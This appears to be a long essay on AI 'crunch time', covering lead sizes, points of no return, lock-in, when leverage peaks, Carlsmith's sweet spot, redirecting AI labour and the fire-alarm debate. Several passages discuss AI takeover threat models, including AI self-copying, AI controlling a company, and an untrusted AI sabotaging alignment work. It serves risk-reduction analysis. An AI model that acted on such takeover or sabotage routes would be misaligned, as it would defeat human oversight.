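Kokotajlo concluded that there was at least a 30% chance that one AI project, or one AI, would become able to take over the world, whether or not it chose to. In his main scenario, the leader starts a year ahead and leaks cut this lead to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But his range for how much faster progress would be, 10 to 100 times, makes six months equivalent to only 5 to 50 years. Six months would match a 30-year lead only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

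He later found a more serious mistake, which he described in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a project has 100 ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival finds 50 ideas a year, it is two years behind, but if it finds 500 a year, the same gap puts it only ten weeks behind.

Kokotajlo compares the two projects to identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the acceleration instead comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks a lot. The wind stands for public discoveries that every project can use.

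If the leader makes only a small part of the discoveries it depends on, keeping a three-year lead during a takeoff ten times faster than normal is almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century. Christiano similarly remarked that a 12-month lead would be as hard to gain as having airplanes 30 years early.

The size of a lead in capability depends on its length and on how quickly capability doubles:

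advantage = 2^(lead / doubling time)

If capability doubles every year, a project with a six-month lead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every two months, the same lead makes it eight times as capable. The table compares this case with one where the advantage stays at 1.4 times and the lead gets shorter.

| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage if the lead stays at six months | Length of the lead if the advantage stays at 1.4 times |
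|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 6 months |
| 6 months | 2 times | 3 months |
| 2 months | 8 times | 1 month |
| 1 month | 64 times | 2 weeks |

Kokotajlo's original argument assumed something like the middle column, and his correction moves the expected outcome towards the last column. Which column is more accurate depends on the source of the acceleration. If it comes mainly from published research and chips that anyone can buy, leads should shrink. If each company's own AI does most of its research and the company keeps the results secret, the time between competitors could stay about the same while the capability gap widens. AI R&D automation therefore makes the middle column more plausible than it would be in an ordinary industry.

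Even an eightfold advantage might not be decisive, since it is far smaller than the increase in effective compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that slightly weaker AI provides almost as much military capability as the best. If so, the runner-up could usually defend itself, at least until capability doubled so quickly that a short delay left it several generations behind.

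Kokotajlo's revised view is more cautious, but he still thinks a decisive advantage is probably more likely this time than in earlier periods of rapid growth. He thinks that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a single company to gain one. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead and win a war, but did not think a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company, perhaps one already under the control of its own AI systems, might not need to fight a government if it could gain control of it through lobbying and activism. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* takes a similar middle position, that continuous progress allows a decisive advantage only if something specific, such as a very large research programme, opens up a gap.

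Rivals may also act before anyone has a decisive advantage. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post about the scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote, imagines that the United States is on course to reach superintelligence three months before China. If both governments know this, China has to decide whether to accept defeat or do something drastic, such as attacking American data centres. The post compares this with the years when only the United States had nuclear weapons and the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to strike the Soviet Union first. The American government decided against it, so such a window need not lead to an attack. But a few leaders would have to make exceptionally important decisions within months, even if AI progress were smooth.

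### Points of no return and lock-in

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues that people who want to reduce the risk should plan around the point of no return, when a bad outcome becomes unavoidable, because it could come years before an AI visibly governs anything. He describes three ways it could happen:

- **A race that nobody can stop.** A developer has a superhuman AI safely confined, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon build and release their own, and there isn't enough time to persuade them not to.
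- **Profits that block a change of course.** Many narrow AI systems spread through the economy and improve faster than safety methods do. So many people make money from them that any attempt to slow down fails politically.
- **Damage to public debate.** AI is not very capable in general but is very good at persuasion. Powerful factions use it so heavily that governments and AI companies can no longer be brought to take the danger seriously.

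In any of these cases, there might be no visible catastrophe on the day itself. In the second case, the economy might be doing very well at the time. Effects can come years after the actions that cause them, just as greenhouse gases keep warming the planet long after people emit them.

Lock-in is a broader term for an arrangement, good or bad, that has become practically permanent. It might be a group's hold on power, a set of values built into the AI systems that run most institutions, or a stable system of rights. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) include the concentration of power and the lock-in of values among the "grand challenges" that rapid AI progress could bring. In the version Forethought published, they describe such challenges as forks in the road and expect that people would have to deal with them much faster than human institutions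 are designed to.

Lock-in matters for crunch time because it makes the decisions that lead to it more important. If a legislature adopts a bad rule about AI and can repeal it two years later, the harm is roughly two years of the bad rule. If the rule lets someone prevent its repeal, the harm includes everything that follows. Two decisions can therefore look almost the same when people make them but differ enormously in how much they affect the future.

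A point of no return creates a period of high leverage just before it only if people can still change course fairly easily until shortly before the end, and then quickly lose that ability. If their influence had instead been falling evenly for 20 years, they would have very little left in the final year. Of Kokotajlo's three cases, the first best fits the pattern of a late, rapid loss, because the developer still has a choice to make but very little time. In the second, people would have had the most influence before so many of them came to depend on the profits.

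People can also try to avoid irreversible steps altogether. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions. They keep the whole process reversible during a cautious decade before superintelligence arrives in 2040 (summarised in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*). If such a plan worked, it would spread important decisions over many years. But the decision to adopt it would itself have a great deal of leverage, and people would have to make it before an intelligence explosion began.

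### How institutions turn a curve into dates

People usually make decisions about AI at specific times, such as when they start a training run, release a model or publish its weights. A company's methods may improve every week, but a training run that takes months produces one new model at the end. Some of these decisions are also much harder to reverse than others. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

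Safety frameworks create further dates, because in them AI companies define levels of dangerous capability and commit to certain safeguards at each level. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

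GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI had first treated a model as High in that area, as a precaution, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra would be Critical, and on 1 September it gave Astra that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on hold until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected organisations on 3 September. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities.

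Astra was close to the trend on Epoch's index, so an ordinary advance in general capability was enough to take OpenAI past a threshold at which it had to decide what safeguards to apply and who could use which abilities. OpenAI made several of these decisions in less than four weeks.

OpenAI reached its judgement on 1 September, using a threshold it had written itself and could have set higher or lower. The model was no more dangerous that day than the day before. OpenAI's earlier statement that it could not rule out Critical capability also suggests a range of uncertainty around the line. An arbitrary line can still have real effects if people have agreed to act when they reach it, just as the exact voting age is arbitrary but determines who can vote.

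The case shows that decisions can cluster when capability is on trend, but not that this cluster contained a large share of the leverage over AI. Other companies will reach similar capability levels, and biological weapons and AI research have separate thresholds. If companies cross these thresholds at different times, there will be a series of short, busy periods, as in Hadshar's timeline with several clusters. A single crunch time would require many of the thresholds to fall close together, or one of them to matter far more than the rest.

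### Does a distinct period need sharp edges?

A commenter under Kokotajlo's post on the date of AI takeover objects that a point of no return depends on what people are able to do, and so is not a fact about the world at all. The commenter gives the example of catching a falling ball in a net. The ball speeds up by 9.8 metres per second every second. If the net can stop it only below 49 metres per second, the point of no return comes after five seconds. If the net can stop it at twice that speed, the point comes after ten. So one can't first find the point of no return and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

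The same commenter expects influence over AI to be far too complicated for anyone to identify a single moment when it ran out. In the commenter's view, humanity lost a little influence when OpenAI was founded, and a little in 1960 when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't set aside his other work for alignment. One could even say that it lost some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection.

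Kokotajlo accepts that the point is relative to a particular group and its abilities. He had defined it as the time when that group loses most of the influence it has now, so influence it had already lost doesn't count. Another commenter defends the idea as a simplified model for reminding people that their influence will run out well before the disaster.

*AI timelines and points of no return* discusses a "soft" point of no return, at which people could still switch off powerful AI systems but governments no longer have the political will to do so. An objection there is that political will fluctuates. Governments that refuse to act this year might agree to act after an accident next year, and then the earlier point would not have been one of no return. The term fits better when something physical or institutional prevents recovery, such as when AI systems control the power supply or have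 copied themselves to places that nobody can reach.

These objections count against precise dates, but a period can be distinct without sharp boundaries. Dusk has no exact starting minute, and the official end of civil twilight, when the sun is six degrees below the horizon, is a convention. Dusk is still a distinct period because the light changes much faster then than during most of the day, falling roughly a hundredfold in about half an hour.

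Human influence over AI could fall in the same way. If people kept most of it for ten years and lost nearly all of it in the eleventh, that year would be distinct even if experts disagreed by several months about when the loss began.

How steeply people's leverage over AI would fall depends on when they permanently lose each way of influencing it, such as passing a law, negotiating a treaty, retraining a model or cutting power to a data centre. If these losses are spread over decades, total leverage will fade slowly. If a single development, such as an AI gaining secure control of its own hardware, removes most of these options at once, leverage will fall steeply even if the AI's abilities have grown smoothly.

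## Whether risk and leverage peak together, and for everyone at once

AI development may be most dangerous at a different time from when people can do most about the danger. A single crunch time requires these two times to roughly coincide. It also requires them to coincide across dangers, such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and across groups of people, such as engineers and legislators.

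### How leverage can peak before risk

The table below gives an invented example. For each year, the second column shows how much of the total risk depends on decisions made that year. The third shows how much people can still influence those decisions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Year | Share of risk (%) | Influenceability | Leverage (product of the two) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.8 | 8 |
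| 3 | 20 | 0.6 | 12 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.2 | 8 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.1 | 2.5 |

Leverage peaks in year three, a year before risk does. The first three years contain 70% of the leverage but only 35% of the risk, so anyone who saved their effort for the most dangerous year would miss most of the opportunity.

Between years three and four, risk doubles but influenceability falls by two-thirds, so leverage falls from 12 to 8. Leverage would have kept rising if influenceability in year four had been above 0.3.

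Leverage is risk multiplied by influenceability. If both factors change smoothly, leverage peaks when one is growing by the same percentage as the other is shrinking. When risk peaks, its growth is zero, so if influenceability is falling at that point, leverage is falling too. Leverage therefore peaks before risk if influenceability keeps falling as the danger approaches, and after risk if influenceability keeps growing.

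The example leaves out work whose benefits come later. A safety technique developed in year one might make the decisions of year four much less dangerous. Counting such work would make leverage peak even earlier.

### Why influence might grow near the end

Stein-Perlman thinks time is more valuable near the end, partly because AI tools will be better and it will be clearer which systems will be dangerous. He also expects governments and companies to be more attentive by then, which might make some measures possible that nobody would consider today.

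In the more crowded field that *Slowing AI* predicts, people would have more influence on AI in total, but each person, including those already working on the problem, might have less. If a hundred times as many people were involved and their combined influence grew tenfold, the average person would have a tenth as much influence as before. Leverage could therefore peak late for society as a whole and early for the people who took an interest first. Stein-Perlman adds that many of the advantages depend on whether the people who matter realise that they are near the end.

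*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes a similar argument when it reconstructs OpenAI's reasons for preferring AGI to come soon and takeoff to be slow. The post argues that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. During takeoff, safety researchers can experiment on very powerful systems. Governments usually regulate in response to something they can see, and then need time to draft and approve the rules. The public can also learn to use AI well and resist its harmful effects. If time during takeoff is worth more, it might make sense to reach takeoff sooner in exchange for a longer takeoff.

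Commenters under the post tried to quantify this tradeoff. One guessed that a six-month pause now would lose about three months later, because chips would keep improving during the pause and speed up later progress. At that rate, the pause would be worthwhile only if a month near the end were worth less than two months now. Another guessed that time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research as time now, which would make the pause a bad trade for that research. A third objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so a company that hurries might lose the early months without gaining any later ones.

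AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a more extreme version of the idea among the objections to slowing down now. In this version, developers should get as close to dangerous AI as possible, then stop and do the safety work. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) recommends something similar for many settings of his model, which is to move quickly to AGI capability and then pause briefly before full deployment.

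In Bostrom's model, waiting lets safety work reduce the chance of a catastrophe, but people go on dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. The longest waits make sense when safety work progresses at an intermediate rate. A short wait is better if progress is very fast, because the risk soon falls, and usually also if it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today, and he cites his earlier work, in which even very long delays can be best for humanity's long-term future if they make extinction less likely. He also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

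### Carlsmith's sweet spot

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, gives a more precise account of when time is most valuable. He describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to greatly improve people's ability to handle the risks of AI, if people can get them to do the work, but have no realistic way to disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place.

The sweet spot is an especially good time for capability restraint, which means deliberately slowing or halting the development of more capable AI. If developers pause for a year during the sweet spot, huge numbers of capable AI systems can work on safety, whereas in an earlier pause most of that work would still depend on people. After the sweet spot, AI systems could take over if they chose to, so people have to rely on the systems' good motives.

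Carlsmith isn't sure that the sweet spot exists. AI might become capable of taking over by the time it can transform safety research, or even before. The sweet spot could also be too narrow to be useful. Suppose it covers three doublings of capability. People would have three years to use it if each doubling took a year, but only three months if each took a month. Even if the sweet spot is wide, people might fail to get useful safety work out of AI systems that could do it.

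People can widen the sweet spot by improving countermeasures such as computer security and monitoring, which raises the level of capability an AI would need to take over. AI can help build these countermeasures. There may also be several sweet spots. AI might be able to help governments negotiate an agreement before it can do alignment research, in which case the best time to use it for diplomacy would come earlier.

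A commenter on the essay objects that Carlsmith treats capability as a single quantity and pays too little attention to differences between developers. Each developer has its own limit on what it can safely handle, and humanity's survival depends on all of them. A careful company might be in the sweet spot with a system that a careless one could not control. Carlsmith replies that his earlier work mentions many of these complications and that he left them out to keep the framework simple.

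Saving restraint for the sweet spot makes most sense if slowing down now leaves less willingness to slow down later. Carlsmith doubts that it does. Early efforts might give governments and companies practice at working together, create ways to check compliance, and make further limits seem politically realistic. He also thinks people are right to be sceptical of anyone who races towards disaster while promising to slow down at the last moment.

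Stein-Perlman likewise thinks that delaying AI now mostly doesn't reduce how much people can delay it later. His main exception is a leading company's head start, which the company can use only once. A temporary ban on the largest training runs could use up that head start by letting other companies catch up. Making computing power more expensive would slow all the companies about equally.

In a later essay, Carlsmith gives an example of how cooperation near the end could depend on what people did earlier. Two countries are deciding whether to rush towards superintelligence. Each believes the chance of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence alone, 60% if its rival does and 10% if both go slowly. A country that expects its rival to rush has a strong reason to rush too. If it expects its rival to go slowly, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which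 could easily outweigh the benefits of winning. It can therefore be stable for both to rush or for both to go slowly, depending on what each expects of the other. Governments form these expectations over years, through inspections, treaties and earlier disputes, so some of the leverage over restraint in the sweet spot comes in the years before it.

Extra time near the end also brings dangers. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, expects leverage to rise gradually as AI approaches a dangerous capability, but points out that staying at that level longer gives thieves more time to steal a model and other developers more time to build a similar one. If people do nothing useful with the extra time, they could end up worse off.

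### Redirecting AI labour

In her 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra argues that in the period between automated AI research and superintelligence, AI companies should move as much AI labour as possible from making AI more capable to protecting society from later systems. AI could work on alignment, fix software vulnerabilities before attackers find them, speed up the detection of new diseases, and help people with opposing interests reach agreements.

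If AI labour is abundant, how companies divide it could have a lot of leverage. Suppose a company gives 5% of its AI labour to protective work and then raises this to 50%. Protective work grows tenfold, while work on capabilities falls by less than half. But a company that does this alone risks losing its lead. Cotra hopes companies would act together if they had a clear warning that superintelligence was 6 to 18 months away. Wiblin notes that none of the companies had promised to redirect any particular fraction of their AI labour.

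The plan requires a long enough window. Cotra thinks it should last at least six months or a year without any drastic slowdown, since people could do very little if AI became superintelligent within days or weeks.

AI also has to acquire its abilities in a helpful order. It might become extremely good at AI research while remaining poor at everything else. Companies would then know that superintelligence was months away but have no AI that could help them prepare. Cotra thinks AI will probably be worse at tasks further from software engineering and machine learning. That would make it fairly useful for technical safety research, much of which resembles machine learning research, but less useful for policy design, negotiation and philosophy. Some of her friends who do technical safety research already work much faster with AI.

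Trust is another difficulty. Wiblin suggests that alignment may be the worst task to give an AI that nobody trusts, because the AI could sabotage work meant to control it. Cotra replies that such an AI would have a similar reason to sabotage work on disease, since it might later want to threaten people with a biological weapon. People would have to check the AI's work carefully, which could use up much of the time it was supposed to save.

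Some protective work would take too long even with trustworthy AI. Cotra's example is the physical infrastructure for stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment. An AI might design an excellent mask within a day but be little help in running the factories that make ten billion of them. She therefore recommends that people specialise now in the tasks that AI will probably be worst at during crunch time.

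Early work has less lasting value on tasks that AI will soon do much better. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if AI is about to transform drug discovery, extra spending on searching for drugs by hand will matter only until it does. Leverage can therefore peak late for research that AI can speed up and early for work that depends on factories or human institutions, even when both protect against the same danger.

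### Whether an early crunch time offers more leverage

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions the idea that if AI research is automated soon, each person who has prepared will have unusually high leverage because few others will have done so. It compares three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

The note distinguishes two ways to improve the future:

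- **Preventing an AI takeover.** The benefit is the reduction in the probability of takeover multiplied by how good the future would be without one.
- **Improving a future without takeover,** for example by preventing a coup. The benefit is the improvement multiplied by the probability that no takeover happens.

People have less reason to prevent an AI takeover if the future would probably go badly even without one, and less reason to improve institutions if AI will probably take over.

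The two authors each estimated how good the future would be without a takeover. Their estimates were 30% to 50% higher if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, mainly because they think a few people are more likely to seize power in a rapid takeoff. The 2035 estimates were also 55% to 90% higher than those for 2045, mainly because they expect authoritarian countries to have more influence by then. On these figures, reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario does as much good as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

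Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers could plausibly meet that higher standard in the 2027 scenario. Funders probably couldn't, because organisations would have little time to hire and train people, so extra money would achieve less. Funders may have more leverage in the 2035 scenario, especially if they can then pay for AIs to do research, since the number of AIs can grow much faster than the number of human staff. The note tentatively recommends the 2045 scenario to people who want to improve a future without takeover, because society would probably have a better chance of avoiding takeover in that scenario.

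The authors call these estimates rough and say they might have reached a different ranking on another day. The two agree that 2035 is the best of the three dates, but one author's figures for the value of the future are about three to five times as high as the other's. The estimates compare different possible futures, not different years within one future, so they can't show when leverage would peak. They do show that leverage depends on what kind of work someone does and whether they contribute money or expertise.

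### Many hard decisions in rapid succession

Discussions of crunch time often focus on AI takeover, but MacAskill and Moorhouse's "grand challenges" also include new weapons, the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space. They expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, so people would have to make many important, hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession.

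To illustrate this, they imagine the past century's events happening ten times as fast. The United States drops the first atomic bomb three months after starting the Manhattan Project. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later thought that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a quite different and much riskier course.

The compression matters more if people's thinking and institutions don't speed up as well, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect both to lag behind technology. They compare the effect to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers could reduce the lag somewhat if decision-makers have access to them and are willing to listen.

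This is probably the best argument for a crunch time that involves many dangers at once, because the same technological acceleration would bring them all closer together in time. But the best time to deal with a danger may come well before it arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an agreement between the United States and China to share the benefits of superintelligence. The danger of domination is greatest after superintelligence is built, but the two countries have the best chance of reaching an agreement while neither knows who will build it first. Both might then prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. Once one of them has won, it no longer has that reason to share.

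The same is true of a country's internal politics. Almost everyone in the United States might now support rules to stop a small group from taking complete control of the government. When it becomes clearer who stands to gain power from AI, those people will have more reason and more means to resist such rules.

Some dates don't depend on AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect governments to make major new agreements about outer space by around 2027. The last significant agreement has remained in force, almost unchanged, for nearly 60 years. If the new ones last as long, diplomats may settle some of the rules for an AI-driven expansion into space long before that expansion is possible.

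### Cyber, biological, economic and political risks

In 2026, AI seems to have reached developers' highest thresholds for cyber risk before those for biological risk. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in September. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) reports that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. This is limited evidence about which danger comes first, since the companies set their own thresholds and tested different models.

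There is also a practical reason to expect cyber risk to rise first. An AI can find and attack a weakness in software entirely by computer, while making a biological weapon still requires materials and laboratory work.

The two fields also differ in how quickly people can defend themselves. Software companies can patch a flaw that an AI finds and send the fix to millions of computers within days, although hospitals and power companies may take much longer to install it. Defenders can therefore keep a lot of influence even when cyber risk is high, particularly if they get the strongest models before attackers do.

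Defences against disease take longer to build than cyber defences. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend stockpiles of protective equipment, systems for tracking new diseases and indoor lamps that disinfect the air with ultraviolet light. Manufacturers must produce this equipment in huge quantities, and people must install and maintain it. Biological risk may therefore peak after cyber risk, even though the best time to prepare for it comes earlier.

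Economic risks will probably build up over a longer period. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI and robots will eventually let factories expand without human labour, and that most of the resulting income will go to the owners of capital and land. They think the expansion would start fairly gradually, because people would have to help build the first capable robots. As with gradual disempowerment, people would probably have the most influence near the beginning, when the economic statistics still look ordinary.

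MacAskill and Moorhouse think people will probably be able to seize power with AI's help before AI could take over alone, since those people would already have money, political office or soldiers. If they succeeded, they would also control later AI, so it couldn't be expected to restore the balance. The most important time to prevent a coup could therefore pass while alignment researchers were still waiting for their own crunch time.

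### Companies, legislatures and voters

When someone's leverage peaks also depends on how long their actions take to have any effect. The latest useful start date is the date the protection has to work minus the time needed to put it in place. The table gives illustrative lead times for several forms of protection, assuming they all have to be ready by January 2030.

| Action | Assumed lead time | Latest start |
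|---|---|---|
| An AI company redirects its AI labour | 1 month | December 2029 |
| A legislature passes a law and brings it into force | 18 months | July 2028 |
| Manufacturers build factories and a stockpile of equipment | 3 years | January 2027 |
| Governments negotiate and set up a new international body | 5 years | January 2025 |

All four actions address the same danger, but their deadlines are almost five years apart, and one has already passed.

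A law can take more than eighteen months to come into effect. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the EU has now postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, more than six years after the proposal. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity and rated one as Critical about seven months later. An AI company can change its training plans in seven months, but most legislatures could do little more than begin hearings.

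Legislatures also tend to act after a problem has become visible. They may lack the political support to pass a strong law until a serious incident occurs, and by then they may have too little time. If public concern rises only in the last year before a dangerous system arrives, a legislature that needs two years to pass a law will not finish in time. Its leverage could then be low throughout, with no real peak.

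Legislators can avoid part of this delay by giving a regulator emergency powers in advance. The regulator could then stop a training run within days. This splits the government's leverage between the time when legislators decide what powers to grant and the time, perhaps years later, when officials decide whether to use them.

Voters have even less control over the timing. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that political terms usually last years and that replacing the head of a company can take months or years. If a crisis begins one year into a four-year presidential term, voters have already made their most important choice and won't elect a president again for three years. Continuous AI progress would not make the crisis any more likely to coincide with an election.

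International agreements may take longer still. In his later essay, Carlsmith is more optimistic about restraint within a country than between countries, because a national government can already make companies obey its laws. Mechanisms such as treaties and international inspectors could restrain countries, but there is no world government to enforce compliance, and creating one might put too much power in one place.

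### One window or several

If takeoff takes many years, several crunch times seem more likely than one. AI would pass the thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and broad economic change at different times, and people might finish responding to one danger before the next became urgent. Each field could have its own crunch time, and companies, regulators and funders could each have their greatest leverage at a different point in it.

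A faster takeoff would bring the dangers closer together. Suppose AI capabilities have to double twice between becoming dangerous in cybersecurity and becoming dangerous in biology. If each doubling takes a year, defenders have two years between the two. If each takes a month, they have two months, and the same few companies and officials may have to deal with both dangers at once. Strong feedback from AI R&D automation could merge several periods of high risk into one.

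A rapid takeoff can bring the risks closer together without bringing all the leverage together, because it does little to shorten election cycles, treaty negotiations or the time needed to build a vaccine factory before robots can do the work. People who depend on these processes would have to act before the dangers converged, perhaps years before, while someone who allocates computing power at an AI company could still make an important difference in the final months.

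The decision most likely to matter in every field is whether to slow AI development. If the leading developers paused for a year, people would have an extra year to patch software, stockpile equipment, debate laws and study alignment. This decision could create a shared crunch time for the few companies and governments able to make it. For most other people, crunch time would come earlier, when they could still help make a pause possible or prepare useful work for the extra year.

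## Whether people inside the period could recognise it

Someone who wants to act during crunch time has to know when it starts, but a decisive period could exist without anyone being able to recognise it in time. Researchers could also recognise it and still fail to persuade the companies and governments that would have to act. Better measurements might help researchers recognise the period, but they wouldn't make rivals agree to slow down.

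### How quickly a belief can change

Whether someone's belief leaps from 5% to 65% or keeps hovering at 48%, as in Hadshar's contrast, depends on how strong the evidence is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how strong it would have to be:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the sign during crunch time / chance of the sign at other times)

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 5% chance that they are in crunch time. They then see a sign that appears in 70% of crunch times and 2% of other periods, so it is 35 times as likely during crunch time. Out of 1,000 such cases, 50 would be crunch times, and 35 of those would show the sign. Of the other 950, 19 would show it too. Someone who sees the sign therefore has a 35 in 54 chance, or about 65%, of being in crunch time.

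Evidence about AI is rarely that clear. The table shows what happens if someone starts at 5% and sees one weaker sign every three months.

| How much likelier each sign is during crunch time | Probability after one year | Probability after two years | Time until the probability passes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 10% | 18% | 4 years 3 months |
| 1.5 times | 21% | 57% | 2 years |
| 2 times | 46% | 93% | 15 months |
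| 3 times | 81% | 99.7% | 9 months |

If each sign were 1.5 times as likely during crunch time as outside it, the person would put the probability that crunch time had begun at 21% after a year and 57% after two. If crunch time lasted twelve months, it would have ended a year before they thought it had probably begun.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that each sign is independent of the others. Four news stories about the same company's sales count as only one sign. Some apparent signs are also almost uninformative. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, total growth speeds up even if neither company grows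 faster.

People don't have to be convinced before they act, though. If a precaution's benefits during crunch time would be ten times its downsides, it is worth taking once the probability of being in crunch time passes 10%. In the example with signs that are 1.5 times as likely, that happens after six months. People can therefore take reversible precautions with small downsides in time, even if they can't become certain in time, and someone whose probability hovers at 48% has good reason to take many of them.

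Hadshar suggests several reasons people might stay uncertain. The most important information may be private to one AI company. Financial incentives, or the strange things AI is doing by then, may distort people's beliefs. People may not have agreed in advance on which signs would count. In 2023, she had not seen any work on what those signs might be.

### The fire-alarm argument

Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no sign would be clear enough for people to act on it together. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care did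 so 10% of the time.

Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish. Each glanced at the others, who were also trying to look calm. In his view, a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door, because most alarms are false. But everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else hears it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

He expects the evidence about AGI to always be open to argument. When a computer beat the world chess champion, people learned something about AI, but they also learned that chess required less general intelligence than they had thought. A sceptic can say of each new achievement that it, too, required less general intelligence than people had thought.

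Even the people closest to a discovery may not realise it is near, and anyone outside the leading project knows even less. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they achieved it. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

Yudkowsky also doubts that experts' long-range forecasts rest on much thought. One survey asked some AI researchers how long it would take until machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their median answer was 121 years. It asked others about every task instead, and their median answer was 44 years. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent researchers to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, only two answered.

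A commenter under the essay compares the situation to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a one. Before every roll, including the last, the player correctly expects to need 20 more rolls. If AGI depends on an insight that could come at any time, forecasts may not shorten as it approaches, even if the forecasters have made no mistake. Smooth progress towards a known level of capability is less like the die, because people can see how far is left to go.

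MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* quotes Yudkowsky, who co-founded the research institute, as concluding that people who wait for certainty will, in the average case, not act "until after it's essentially over".

In the main reply, Grace (2021) agrees that embarrassment makes people respond too slowly to danger, but disagrees that they need an alarm to overcome it. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though a fire alarm was also ringing. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly been unwilling to leave before finishing their meals or paying.

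Grace thinks concern usually grows as evidence accumulates, discussion increases and a few people speak up early despite the embarrassment. *Beyond fire alarms*, a summary of her argument on LessWrong, lists climate change, the ozone hole, recombinant DNA, Covid and nuclear weapons as risks that people took seriously without a single moment when it became acceptable to worry. This is a good reply to the claim that people will do nothing without an alarm. It is less reassuring if crunch time lasts a year or less, because public concern about most of these risks took much longer to build.

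Another commenter under Yudkowsky's essay points out that people respond to fire alarms partly because they did fire drills at school. If that is right, governments and companies could choose a somewhat arbitrary sign in advance and practise responding to it. The capability thresholds in companies' safety frameworks are an attempt at something similar.

### Cotra's indicators

In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra lists what she would want AI companies to publish so that outsiders could notice an intelligence explosion early:

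- **Internal benchmark scores every three months.** Companies usually publish scores when they release a model. A company that kept its best model for its own research could be far ahead of its public products without anyone outside knowing.
- **Code that AI both writes and reviews.** Companies like to announce how much of their code AI writes. Cotra would rather know the share of changes that AI mostly writes and AI also mostly checks, because this shows how far staff trust its judgement as well as how capable it is.
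- **Authority handed to AI.** Research can't go extremely fast while people still have to manage and approve everything, so a rapid explosion would require AI to take over most of those decisions too.
- **Observed research productivity.** If a company is making discoveries faster than before, the acceleration has already begun.

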